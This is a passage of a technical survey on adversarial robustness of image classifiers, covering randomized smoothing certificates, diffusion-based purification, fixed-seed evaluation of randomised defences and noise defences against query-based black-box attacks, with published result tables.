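Averaging the losses of the separate copies, as ordinary EOT does, gives a weaker attack. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.01 on another. Lowering the second probability to 0.0001 raises the average loss from 2.36 to 4.66, although that copy was already misclassified and its vote does not change. The same change raises the loss of the average probability only from 0.79 to 0.80, so an attack that maximises this loss has to lower the probability on the copy that is still classified correctly to make much progress.

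With a single noisy copy per step, this attack did worse on CIFAR-10 than ordinary PGD against the base network. It improved as Salman and colleagues added copies, up to about 128, and accuracy under attack fell towards the certified accuracy. As with other randomised defences, an evaluator who used too few copies would therefore have overestimated the robustness of these networks, but this would not have affected the certificate.

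### Why a single noisy run is not enough

The theorem guarantees the majority answer. A classifier that adds noise once and returns the result has no fixed answer to guarantee, and in the example on the line it is wrong 33% of the time at $x = 0.5$ even without an attack. The proof still gives a lower bound on its chance of being right. With $\sigma = 1$, $p_A = 0.99$ and a perturbation of length 1, the bound is $\Phi(2.33 - 1)$, or about 91%, while the majority vote is always right under the same attack. The bound for a single run falls to one half at the edge of the certified radius.

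A real system cannot take a vote over infinitely many copies. To make a prediction without a certificate, Cohen and colleagues classify a smaller number of copies and abstain if the two leading labels have too close a vote. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, a vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it took 15 seconds, was right on 69% and abstained on 1%.

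An attacker can exploit the abstentions. A perturbation slightly shorter than the true robust radius may leave A with barely more than half of the vote, so a system with few copies will often abstain. It won't return the wrong class, but abstaining may be nearly as harmful for a self-driving car or a spam filter. A defender can prevent this by certifying a smaller radius, within which A keeps a clear lead.

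### A network that copes with noise

Invariance to noise protects a smoothed classifier, although Gao and colleagues saw it as a weakness of random transformations. If the network gives the same label to almost all the noisy copies of an input, the boundary must be far from that input. If the labels vary too much under noise, $p_A$ is near or below one half, and the certified radius is tiny or there is none.

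This is why Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this training approximately maximises the chance that the network labels a noisy copy correctly. The noise in training should match the noise in the vote. Certified accuracy fell when the two differed, apparently more when the training noise was too weak than when it was too strong. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) also show that certified accuracy drops sharply on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when networks are trained without noise.

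Language models need noise training too. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) converted measurements of network traffic into text and used language models to classify the traffic as an attack or not. Without noise training, smoothing certified 14% to 33% of cases in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, and 57% in the fourth. With noise training, certified accuracy was 68% to 100% on two of three datasets. On the third, it stayed at 24% or below until Li doubled the number of noisy copies of each training example, which raised it to 76% for one model and 69% for the other.

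Li added noise only to features a remote attacker controls, such as packet sizes and port numbers. Noise in the other features protects against changes the attacker cannot make, and it can still split the vote. With this restriction, abstentions on one dataset fell from 68% to 8%, though much of that drop came from using the same kind of noise as in training.

Adversarial training can improve the base network further if the attack targets the vote. Salman and colleagues used their attack on the averaged probability to find adversarial examples, then trained the network on noisy copies of them. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy rose from 43% to 58% at a radius of 0.5, and from 22% to 38% at a radius of 1. Ordinary adversarial training gave noticeably less certified robustness, because it prepares the network for small perturbations of clean images, while the vote depends on how the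 network classifies very noisy images.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least $r$. These are the CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues with noise training:

| Noise | Clean | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
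| σ = 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| σ = 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

Increasing $\sigma$ from 0.12 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 36 points. The zeros occur because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. At $\sigma = 0.25$, for example, 100,000 copies cannot certify a radius above 0.95 even if the classifier gives them all the same label.

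A denoiser offers another way to cope with noise. The defender removes the noise from each copy before classifying it, so the base classifier becomes

$$f(x+\epsilon) = f_{\text{cls}}\big(\text{denoise}(x+\epsilon)\big)$$

The theorem holds for any base classifier, so the denoiser needs no guarantee of its own. The classifier $f_{\text{cls}}$ can be an ordinary network that was never trained on noisy images. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from images, as the denoiser and applied a single denoising step to each copy.

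Another approach is to choose the noise level $\sigma$ separately for each image, since some images tolerate far more noise than others. But an attacker might then change the image so that the system picks a different $\sigma$, which would break the proof. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the guarantee still holds if $\sigma$ is constant throughout the certified ball, and they checked their proof by computer. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose $\sigma$ from a short list, and certify that choice as well. If the choice of $\sigma$ has a certified radius of 0.6 and the label has one of 0.8, the final radius is 0.6. Each certificate gets half of the permitted error, so the total stays at 0.1%.

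The table compares these approaches on ImageNet. "Multiscale" is a rival method from 2024 that also varies the noise between images. The figures in the last four rows come from Sun and colleagues, who used 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000.

| Method | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, σ = 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% |
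| Noise training, σ = 1 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% |
| Denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Denoiser, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale, σ chosen per image | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing, σ chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Denoising does much better than noise training, though part of the improvement surely comes from bigger networks. The denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier another 305 million, while Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million.

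The benefit of choosing $\sigma$ for each image is less clear. Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 8.6% to 17.1% over Multiscale at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, which amount to between 2.8 and 7 percentage points. A denoiser with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.5 does better than dual smoothing at each of those radii and on clean images. But dual smoothing can also certify some images at a radius of 2, where the fixed-$\sigma$ denoiser certifies none.

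Newer methods are not better at every radius either. In 2019, Salman and colleagues used adversarial training of the vote to certify 56% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, below the denoiser's 64.4%. But they also certified 28% at a radius of 2 with a ResNet-50, which is higher than every row in the table. On CIFAR-10, they certified 38% at a radius of 1, compared with 28.6% for the denoiser. They chose the best network for each radius, so a single network may not achieve all these figures.

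### The cost of sampling

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Larger base networks have since offset much of the gain from faster hardware. Sun and colleagues used a diffusion model and only 10,000 copies, and needed 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a newer card, or 23 seconds with dual smoothing. Li used only 200 copies for the language models, which limits the radius to $1.83\sigma$.

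Several groups have tried to avoid most of this sampling by relaxing the guarantee. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the certificate with a test that needs only one run of the network, and tune it on a set of sample images. A vote over 50 copies still chooses the label. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the test approved 56.1% of images, while ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies certified 70.1%. The guarantee is that, on average over future images, the system will approve no more than 5% whose answer an attacker has changed. That may suit a service with many ordinary users, but it gives no guarantee for the particular image an attacker chooses.

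Lin and colleagues run the network once and approximate how its outputs would vary under noise by treating the network as linear around the image. They then sample from this approximation, which takes far less computation, and report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. Their lower bound on $p_A$ accounts for sampling error within the approximation. The linear approximation assumes that the noise is small, but at $\sigma = 0.25$ a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 14 away from the original in ℓ2, so the approximation has to hold over a distance many times larger than the certified radius.

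*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) provides a different kind of certificate that needs no noise. Its network uses matrices that only rotate or reflect the data, and it moves information between parts of the image by shifts. No layer can lengthen a perturbation, so the whole network can't either, however many layers it has. If there are two classes and the sign of a single score decides between them, the certified radius is the absolute value of that score. Computing it takes one run of the network, and there is no chance of a false certificate.

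Such networks have historically been less accurate than smoothing on large images. Zargarbashi and colleagues quote 35.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14 for an earlier such network, against 56.1% for smoothing, though the designs differ. Hu and colleagues scaled their network to between one and two billion parameters and improved on earlier such networks by up to 8 points at a radius of 1.

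### Weak guarantees for each pixel

Smoothing with normal noise certifies an ℓ2 distance, while many of the attacks described earlier have an ℓ∞ budget. If an attacker can change each of $d$ values by up to $\varepsilon$, the ℓ2 length of the whole change can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. An ℓ2 radius of $r$ therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only $r/\sqrt{d}$.

A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values. For such an image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness to a change of about 0.33/255 in every value (0.5 divided by the square root of 150,528), which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The same radius covers much larger changes if they affect fewer values, such as 127/255 in one value or about 13/255 in each of 100.

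The conversion is less severe for CIFAR-10. A budget of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, and Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images at that budget with a clean accuracy of 86.2%. The usual budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. Salman and colleagues certified 24% of images at a radius of 1.75, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A better attack could still lower the 44.04%, but smoothing would have to improve a great deal to certify that many images.

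On ImageNet, even half that budget is out of reach with these methods. Certifying changes of up to 4/255 in every value requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.09. With 100,000 copies, that radius requires noise of at least $\sigma = 1.6$ and complete agreement among the copies. Noise of only $\sigma = 1$ reduced the noise-trained network's clean accuracy to 44%.

A more careful conversion would not give a larger ℓ∞ radius, because the changes allowed by an ℓ∞ bound form a cube, and any larger cube would have corners outside the certified ℓ2 ball. For each of those corners, some base classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ would change its majority answer there. A stronger ℓ∞ guarantee therefore needs either another kind of noise or more information about the network.

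Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise, which partly answers the objection about dimension. A network that averages each block of 2 × 2 pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, because the noise in the four pixels partly cancels. Doubling an image's width and height therefore allows twice the noise and twice the ℓ2 radius for the same accuracy. But $\sqrt{d}$ doubles too, so the guarantee for each value stays the same. A radius of 0.5 on an image 56 pixels wide and a radius of 2 on one 224 pixels wide both guarantee about 1.3/255 per value. At a radius of 2, the highest certified accuracy among the ImageNet results above is 28%.

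## Diffusion purification: how much of the robustness is noise?

Some of the smoothed classifiers above use a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy of an image before the vote. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, takes no vote. It adds noise to an image once, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Without a vote there is no certificate, so researchers have to measure its robustness with attacks. The robustness they report on CIFAR-10 for DiffPure and close copies of it ranges from 17% to 88%, depending on the attack and on whether the attacker knows the noise.

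### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure first mixes the image $x$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over 1,000 steps. For CIFAR-10, DiffPure stops at step 100, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.90. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 41 on the 0-to-255 scale, while an attacker with the usual budget can change a colour value by at most 8. This much noise is meant to drown out the perturbation.

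The reverse process takes another 100 steps. At each one, a network produces an estimate $\hat\epsilon$ of the noise in the current image. DiffPure subtracts a small part of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise $z_t$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z_t$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is $\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, $c_t = (1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ is the share of the estimate to subtract, and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of fresh noise. This denoising method is called DDPM. A variant, DDIM, leaves out $z_t$, so only the noise added at the start is random.

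Too much noise erases the object along with the perturbation. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) tried between 30 and 300 forward steps. Clean accuracy fell as the number of steps increased, while accuracy under attack rose up to about 200 steps and then fell.

### Better gradients, lower scores

PGD needs a gradient through the whole process. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, and for 100 runs of a large network this takes more memory than most graphics cards have. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation for the gradient. This gradient is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make it inaccurate. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% under AutoAttack with this gradient at ε = 8/255.

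Lee and Kim instead backpropagated through a shortened process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step reduced accuracy to 46.84%. PGD with averaging and the adjoint gradient left accuracy at 74.38%. Both attacks averaged over the noise, so the gap of 27.5 points comes mainly from the gradient method. BPDA was the weakest attack, leaving accuracy at 81.45%.

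AutoAttack was also weaker than PGD here, leaving 63.60% accuracy with the shortened process. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) attributes this to AutoAttack accepting a candidate after a single error, which may be due to chance. The same flaw had weakened it against random transformations. Changing AutoAttack to test each candidate 20 times and keep the most damaging one lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 62.11% to 56.25%.

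Liu and colleagues also computed the exact gradient by storing some intermediate results and recomputing the rest. The table compares their PGD results with the two earlier figures.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Gradient | Steps × draws | Attacker knows the noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, as first reported | Adjoint | AutoAttack | No | 70.64% |
| DiffPure | Shortened process | 200 × 20 | No | 46.84% |
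| DiffPure | Exact | 20 × 10 | No | 55.96% |
| DiffPure | Exact | 200 × 20 | No | 48.93% |
| Smaller DDPM version | Exact | 20 × 10 | No | 47.27% |
| Smaller DDPM version | Exact | 200 × 20 | No | 41.02% |
| Smaller DDPM version | Exact | One known draw | Yes | 16.80% |

With 200 steps and 20 draws, the shortened process and the exact gradient give similar results for DiffPure, so the shortcut seems to weaken the attack only slightly. The 16.80% accuracy is for a version with a smaller diffusion model, which was already less robust than DiffPure under the same attack. When the attacker knew the noise, that version's accuracy fell from 47.27% to 16.80%, so the drop should be measured from 47.27% rather than 70.64%.

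Even at 46.84%, DiffPure is well below adversarial training. In Lee and Kim's comparison, an adversarially trained classifier of the same size kept 66.01% accuracy under PGD. Purifying images before an adversarially trained classifier did not help either, and lowered one such network's accuracy under attack from 69.03% to 58.24%. Lee and Kim improved purification by applying it to each image eight times, with little noise at first and more later, and combining ten such runs. This raised accuracy under attack to 55.82%.

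DiffPure did better on ImageNet. At ε = 4/255, its robust accuracy was 38.71% and its clean accuracy was 71.5%. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison scored 39.11% and 63.9%, respectively. But the ImageNet attack on DiffPure used only 20 steps.

### Fixing the seed

A computer generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. In a fixed-seed evaluation, the evaluator uses the same seed for the attack and the final test. DiffPure then applies the same noise every time it processes a given image, so it behaves as an ordinary function with one gradient. PGD can follow that gradient without averaging over random noise.

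Liu and colleagues fixed different parts of the noise in turn and revealed them to the attacker. With DDPM, knowing the forward noise lowered accuracy only from 47.27% to 45.41%, while knowing the reverse noise lowered it to 35.25% and knowing both lowered it to 16.80%. The DDIM version, which has no reverse noise, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the forward noise. These results don't fit the usual explanation for DiffPure's robustness, that the forward noise washes out the perturbation. If that were true, revealing the forward noise should affect DDPM and DDIM about equally, and neither should lose most of its robustness.

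Liu Yuezhang and Xue-Xin Wei ran the same kind of test in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, first published in 2025 and revised in 2026. Their attacks took 40 steps, and those that used averaging took 15 draws per step.

| Data and budget | Attack | Clean | One new draw per step | Averaged over draws | Fixed seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 86.0% | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
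| ImageNet, 4/255 | BPDA | 67.2% | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

(The clean figures are for random noise. Fixing the seed changed them by about a point or less.)

Yuezhang and Wei split accuracy under attack into two parts. They regard the accuracy that remains when the seed is fixed as genuine robustness. They call the rest the randomness residual and attribute it to gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under single-draw PGD is 71.9%, of which 23.7 points remain when the seed is fixed and 48.2 points, about two-thirds, are residual.

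The ImageNet row is much less informative. Full gradients took too much compute there, so Yuezhang and Wei used BPDA, which is a poor attack on diffusion models because it relies on the purified image being close to the original. The purified image is usually several times further from the clean image than the attacked image was. With random noise and averaging, BPDA lowered accuracy by only 8 points. Liu and colleagues used exact gradients at the same budget, with 200 steps and 20 draws, and lowered a purified ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 80.31% to 35.31% without knowing the noise. All three attacked figures in the ImageNet row are therefore probably too high, and the gaps between them could be quite different under a better attack.

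### What survives when the noise is known

Yuezhang and Wei found that DiffPure moves attacked images further from the clean image, although it is supposed to work by moving them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance from the clean image was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after. Most of this movement comes from the noise. When they purified one image repeatedly with new noise, the results lay 3.28 from their centre on average, compared with only 0.24 when they kept the noise fixed and varied the input by random perturbations of length about 1.00.

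So with known noise, the purifier moves all the versions of an image to much the same new place, and the differences between them shrink. Yuezhang and Wei measure this with a compression rate. For an image $x_0$, a small random perturbation $\eta$ and a purifier $f_\xi$ with its noise fixed at $\xi$, it is

$$\frac{\|f_\xi(x_0+\eta) - f_\xi(x_0)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

At a rate of 0.23, a perturbation of 8/255 reaches the classifier as if it were about 1.8/255. An undefended classifier withstands an attack that small on some images. Its accuracy at the reduced budget can therefore be used to predict the purifier's fixed-seed accuracy without attacking the purifier.

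| Purifier on CIFAR-10 | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured, fixed seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, the standard version | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DDPM without the forward noise | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions rank the three purifiers correctly and are fairly close to the measured values. Leaving out the forward noise made the purifier more robust in this test, which is further evidence against the idea that this noise does the purifying. Increasing the number of denoising steps from 10 to 150 also raised standard DDPM's fixed-seed accuracy from 0.1% to 35.3%.

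The compression comes from the denoising network, which moves an image towards more probable ones. Suppose the images follow a normal distribution, and each step moves an image by $h$ times the gradient of its log-probability. Each step then multiplies a perturbation by $1 - h/s^2$ in a direction where images have standard deviation $s$. With $h = 0.00005$, a perturbation along a direction with $s = 0.01$ halves at every step, while one along a direction with $s = 1$ hardly changes. The purifier therefore mostly removes changes that natural images seldom show.

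An attacker can exploit this by choosing changes that the purifier keeps. The compression rate is an average over random perturbations, most of which lie in the unnatural directions, so using it should somewhat overestimate robustness to an attack. This may be why the first two predictions in the table are too high.

### A fixed-seed test that found the opposite

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues had already fixed DiffPure's seed and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Under A-PGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, DiffPure kept 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random noise and 67% with a single fixed seed. Alternating between two seeds gave 83%, and using three matched the random version. They concluded that most of the robustness came from the denoising and a smaller part from the randomness.

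The disagreement probably comes mainly from the strength of the attack. DiffPure's clean accuracy is about 90%, so an attack that leaves it at 88% has barely lowered it. Stronger attacks reduced the same defence's accuracy to 46.84% and 48.93%. Since the attack is so weak even against random noise, the 67% accuracy it leaves with fixed noise is weak evidence of how robust the denoising is.

The gradient may explain the weakness. Lucas and colleagues used DiffPure's published code and do not say how they computed the gradient. If they kept its adjoint method, the numerical errors would have remained after they fixed the seed, and their 67% would partly reflect masking unrelated to randomness.

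They also describe the noise added at the start as DiffPure's only random component, although the reverse process adds noise too. If that later noise stayed random, their test fixed only part of the randomness. This explanation looks weaker than the other two, because knowing the forward noise alone made a difference of only 1.9 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The 21-point drop suggests that the seed may have fixed some of the later noise as well.

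Their result for randomised smoothing is easier to accept. Lucas and colleagues compared smoothing that drew fresh noise for each image with smoothing that reused the same noise for every image. The two differed under PGD when they used one noisy copy of the image, but were equally robust from about five copies. A vote over many copies depends little on which copies the defender drew, so knowing the draw should help an attacker little. They also found almost no difference for a third defence, which adds noise and then refines the image with an energy-based model, a network that scores how natural an image looks.

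Unlike smoothing, DiffPure returns the answer from a single draw of noise. Liu and colleagues point out that averaging over noise can make the loss surface smooth even if the surface for each draw is steep. A DiffPure user gets the steep surface for one draw, and the image is protected because the attacker doesn't know which draw it is.

### Masking or a well-kept secret

Yuezhang and Wei count the entire residual as gradient masking. In a fixed-seed test, however, the attacker knows the random values the defence draws. Real attackers usually don't, though they could if the defender reused one seed or generated random numbers predictably. Some of the residual may therefore be real protection, at least against a single attempt.

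Let $A$ be the accuracy measured with random noise, $A_{\text{fixed}}$ the fixed-seed accuracy, and $A^*$ the accuracy under the best possible attack by someone who does not know the draw. Then

$$A - A_{\text{fixed}} = (A - A^*) + (A^* - A_{\text{fixed}})$$

Only the first bracket measures masking, because it is how far the attack falls short of the best one available. The second bracket is the robustness gained by keeping the random draw secret. If the fixed-seed attack is also the best possible, it equals the matching penny gap of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues.

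The earlier coin toss between two classifiers on the number line, where no single move fools both, shows how large the second bracket can be. An attacker who knows how the coin landed always succeeds, so fixed-seed accuracy is 0%, but without that knowledge even a perfect attack succeeds only half the time. The residual is therefore 50 points, and none of it is masking. With stochastic activation pruning, by contrast, nearly all of the residual was masking, because BPDA broke the defence without knowing the draw.

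Nobody knows $A^*$ for DiffPure, but better attacks give a lower bound on the masking. For Yuezhang and Wei's CIFAR-10 purifier, averaging over 15 draws lowered accuracy by 12.6 points, so at least that much of the 48.2-point residual was masking. Liu and colleagues' smaller version had a residual of 30.5 points under their standard attack. The stronger attack removed 6.3 points, and the remaining 24 or so could be either masking or real protection.

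The directions of the attacks suggest that some of the robustness is real. Yuezhang and Wei compared the perturbations that PGD found for the same image under two different seeds, and the mean correlation was 0.08. Accuracy was 77.4% when a perturbation made for one seed was tested under another. Averaging over draws raised the correlation with the fixed-seed perturbation to 0.17.

Better averaging could not raise the correlation very far. If the perturbation for each draw is scaled to a vector of length 1, the average correlation of any single direction with these vectors is at most the length of their mean. The square of that length is the average correlation between two independent draws, which is about 0.08, so the ceiling is about $\sqrt{0.08}$, or 0.29. Even an attacker who averaged over unlimited draws would get a direction far from the best one for the draw that DiffPure uses.

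Yuezhang and Wei use a simple geometric model to explain why this matters. They assume that a perturbation fools the classifier only if its component along one adversarial direction is long enough. A perturbation with a correlation of 0.17 then succeeds only if the boundary in that direction lies within 17% of the budget. In their experiments the residual fell as the correlation rose, but every attack without the seed had a correlation below about 0.2, so correlations between there and 1 are untested. The model also leaves out the possibility that a quite different perturbation works moderately well on many draws.

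Liu and colleagues looked for such a perturbation in a setting that was easier for the attacker. They limited the defence to 128 known sets of noise and averaged the gradient over all 128, so the average had no sampling error. A step along this average still raised the loss much less than a step computed for one known set. This supports the view that no single direction works for all the noise. But they took only one gradient step, so a longer attack might have found a better perturbation, and they measured the loss rather than accuracy.

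Lee and Kim took a vote over up to 40 purification runs, which raised clean accuracy and left accuracy under attack about the same. Most attacked images must therefore have been classified correctly on either a clear majority or a clear minority of runs, because if each had been classified correctly on slightly under half, the vote would have misclassified almost all the attacked images. This could be because each run is vulnerable in a different direction, so one perturbation can fool only a few runs, but a poor attack would produce the same pattern.

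### Randomness as something to add

Liu and colleagues think the randomness can be used to increase robustness, so they added an extra random correction to DiffPure's reverse process. Accuracy under attack at 8/255 rose from 55.96% to 59.77%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.26% to 85.25%. Gao and colleagues described a similar trade-off for other random changes to the input. The extra noise slightly lowered accuracy under an ℓ2 attack.

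They give two reasons why noisier gradients should help. The attacker needs more draws to estimate the average direction, and the average direction matches any particular draw less well. Only the second improves robustness in the sense used here. The first increases the computation the attack needs, and a gain of 3.8 points is small enough to disappear if the attacker uses more draws.

The attack takes a lot of computation, though. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards to attack 1,024 ImageNet images with 200 steps and 20 draws, or about 1.3 hours on one card per image. That would deter someone who needs thousands of adversarial images, but hardly someone who needs one. Any protection from the secret draw also applies to only one attempt, since an attacker who can resubmit the image gets a new draw each time.

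Defenders can also try to increase the robustness that does not depend on keeping the noise secret. Liu and colleagues continued training the diffusion model on images with both Gaussian noise and perturbations aimed at a classifier. Under the stronger attack, DiffPure's accuracy rose from 48.93% to 55.76%. Accuracy also rose when the attacker knew all the noise, so the model had become better at removing perturbations. On ImageNet, the gain was only half a percentage point.

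### Purifiers in 2026

Some newer purifiers search for a cleaner image instead of running the reverse process once. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, denoise the current image at two or three noise levels. With two levels, the heavily denoised version $u_c$ has lost most of the perturbation along with some detail, and the lightly denoised version $u_f$ has kept more of both. Their method moves the image towards

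$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

and repeats this with new noise at every step. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much detail to restore.

This search runs an optimisation inside the defence, so a proper attack has to differentiate through each update. Wesego and Rooshenas found that attacks which skip this can greatly overstate the robustness of such purifiers, much as the adjoint gradient did for DiffPure. They tested TARO with averaged versions of PGD, BPDA and AutoAttack, and with DiffBreak, which uses smooth, low-frequency changes. They report that TARO was more accurate than earlier purifiers under ℓ∞ attacks, but that ℓ2 attacks remained harder to resist.

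Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked diffusion purifiers without using the targets' gradients. They ran PGD on a DDIM purifier with only three denoising steps, averaging over five draws per step, and tested the resulting images on eight other defences: two filters, JPEG compression and five diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure. At ε = 4/255 on ImageNet-style photographs, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. If that average weights all eight defences equally, the five diffusion purifiers must have failed at least 68.6% of the time on average, even if the filters and JPEG compression always failed.

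The attacker knew the undefended classifier behind the purifiers, and the average does not show how DiffPure itself did. But these perturbations worked without knowledge of the target's noise, and apparently did more damage than BPDA did to Yuezhang and Wei's ImageNet purifier at the same budget, even when that purifier's seed was fixed. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and images differ. It still suggests that much of the 29.5-point residual on ImageNet was masking, and that different draws, and even different purifiers, share more weaknesses than the low correlations between attack directions would imply.

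## Attackers who can only send queries, and attackers who try again

Most attacks on randomised defences so far have used the network's gradient. An attacker who can only send images to a service and read its answers has to estimate the gradient from those answers, and noise makes this much harder. But an attacker who can send many queries can also send the same image repeatedly, and a classifier whose answers vary will eventually make a mistake.

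### Measuring a slope through noise

Let $f(x)$ be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The attacker wants to push it below zero. NES, a standard query attack, picks a random direction $u$, moves the image a small step $\mu$ along it and computes

$$g = \frac{f(x+\mu u) - f(x)}{\mu}\,u$$

The average of $g$ over many directions approximates the gradient. Square Attack uses the same difference to check whether a random change lowers $f$, and keeps the change only if it does.

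Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied a defence that adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\nu$ to every image it receives. The attacker then measures

$$g = \frac{f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1) - f(x+\nu v_2)}{\mu}\,u$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are separate draws, so the noise does not cancel. In a linear model, the difference that the attacker wants to measure is proportional to $\mu$, and the typical error is proportional to $\sqrt{2}\,\nu$. With noise of 0.02 (about 5 on the 0-to-255 scale) and a step of 0.001, the error is about 28 times the signal, and the measured difference has the right sign only 51% of the time. With a step of 0.02 the figure is 70%, and with 0.05 it is 84%.

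The attacker can therefore either average repeated measurements or take larger steps. At a step of 0.001, the attacker would have to repeat each measurement 800 times to reduce the error to the size of the signal. A step of 0.028 does the same without extra queries, at least in a linear model. But in a real network, a larger step gives a poorer estimate of the local slope. When Qin and colleagues raised the step from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, the share of images on which NES failed rose from 5.1% to 22.8%.

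Byun, Go and Kim (2021) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that even small noise neutralises most query attacks. Qin and colleagues thought such results overestimated the defence because they didn't account for attackers taking larger steps. With noise and step size both at 0.01, the NES attack almost always succeeded on CIFAR-10.

Their theory also depends on the ratio $\nu/\mu$. The number of queries in their bound grows with $(\nu/\mu + 0.71)^2$, so it is about 860 times as large at a ratio of 20 as with no noise. However, this is an upper bound on the number of queries the attack needs to make progress, and a cleverer attack might need far fewer. They also conclude that averaging has limited value, because their bound for an attacker who averages has a term that never shrinks. That term looks like an artifact of the proof, since unlimited averaging would give the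 attacker exact differences of the noise-averaged score.

### What the noise is worth

The table shows how often three attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 within 10,000 queries per image, at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255). Qin and colleagues tuned the step size and the number of averaged answers for each attack. The Bandit attack estimates gradients and reuses information from earlier steps.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | Square Attack |
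|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 95.0% | 52.2% | 88.4% |
| Trained on noise, none added later | 91.7% | 59.3% | 88.4% | 93.9% |
| Trained on noise, noise of 0.05 added | 92.4% | 48.4% | 15.9% | 62.2% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 19.3% | 37.7% | 50.1% |
| Adversarial training, noise of 0.05 added | 87.4% | 15.8% | 10.9% | 27.0% |

Small noise alone lowers accuracy by 3 points and barely hinders two of the attacks. Larger noise works much better, but the network has to stay accurate when it is added. Adversarially trained networks already do, and adding noise to one nearly halves Square Attack's success rate while lowering clean accuracy by about 2 points.

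These success rates may understate the protection. Qin and colleagues count an attack as successful once the correct class no longer scores highest on a query. Over thousands of queries to a noisy classifier, some of those errors will be due to chance, and the classifier may label the same image correctly next time.

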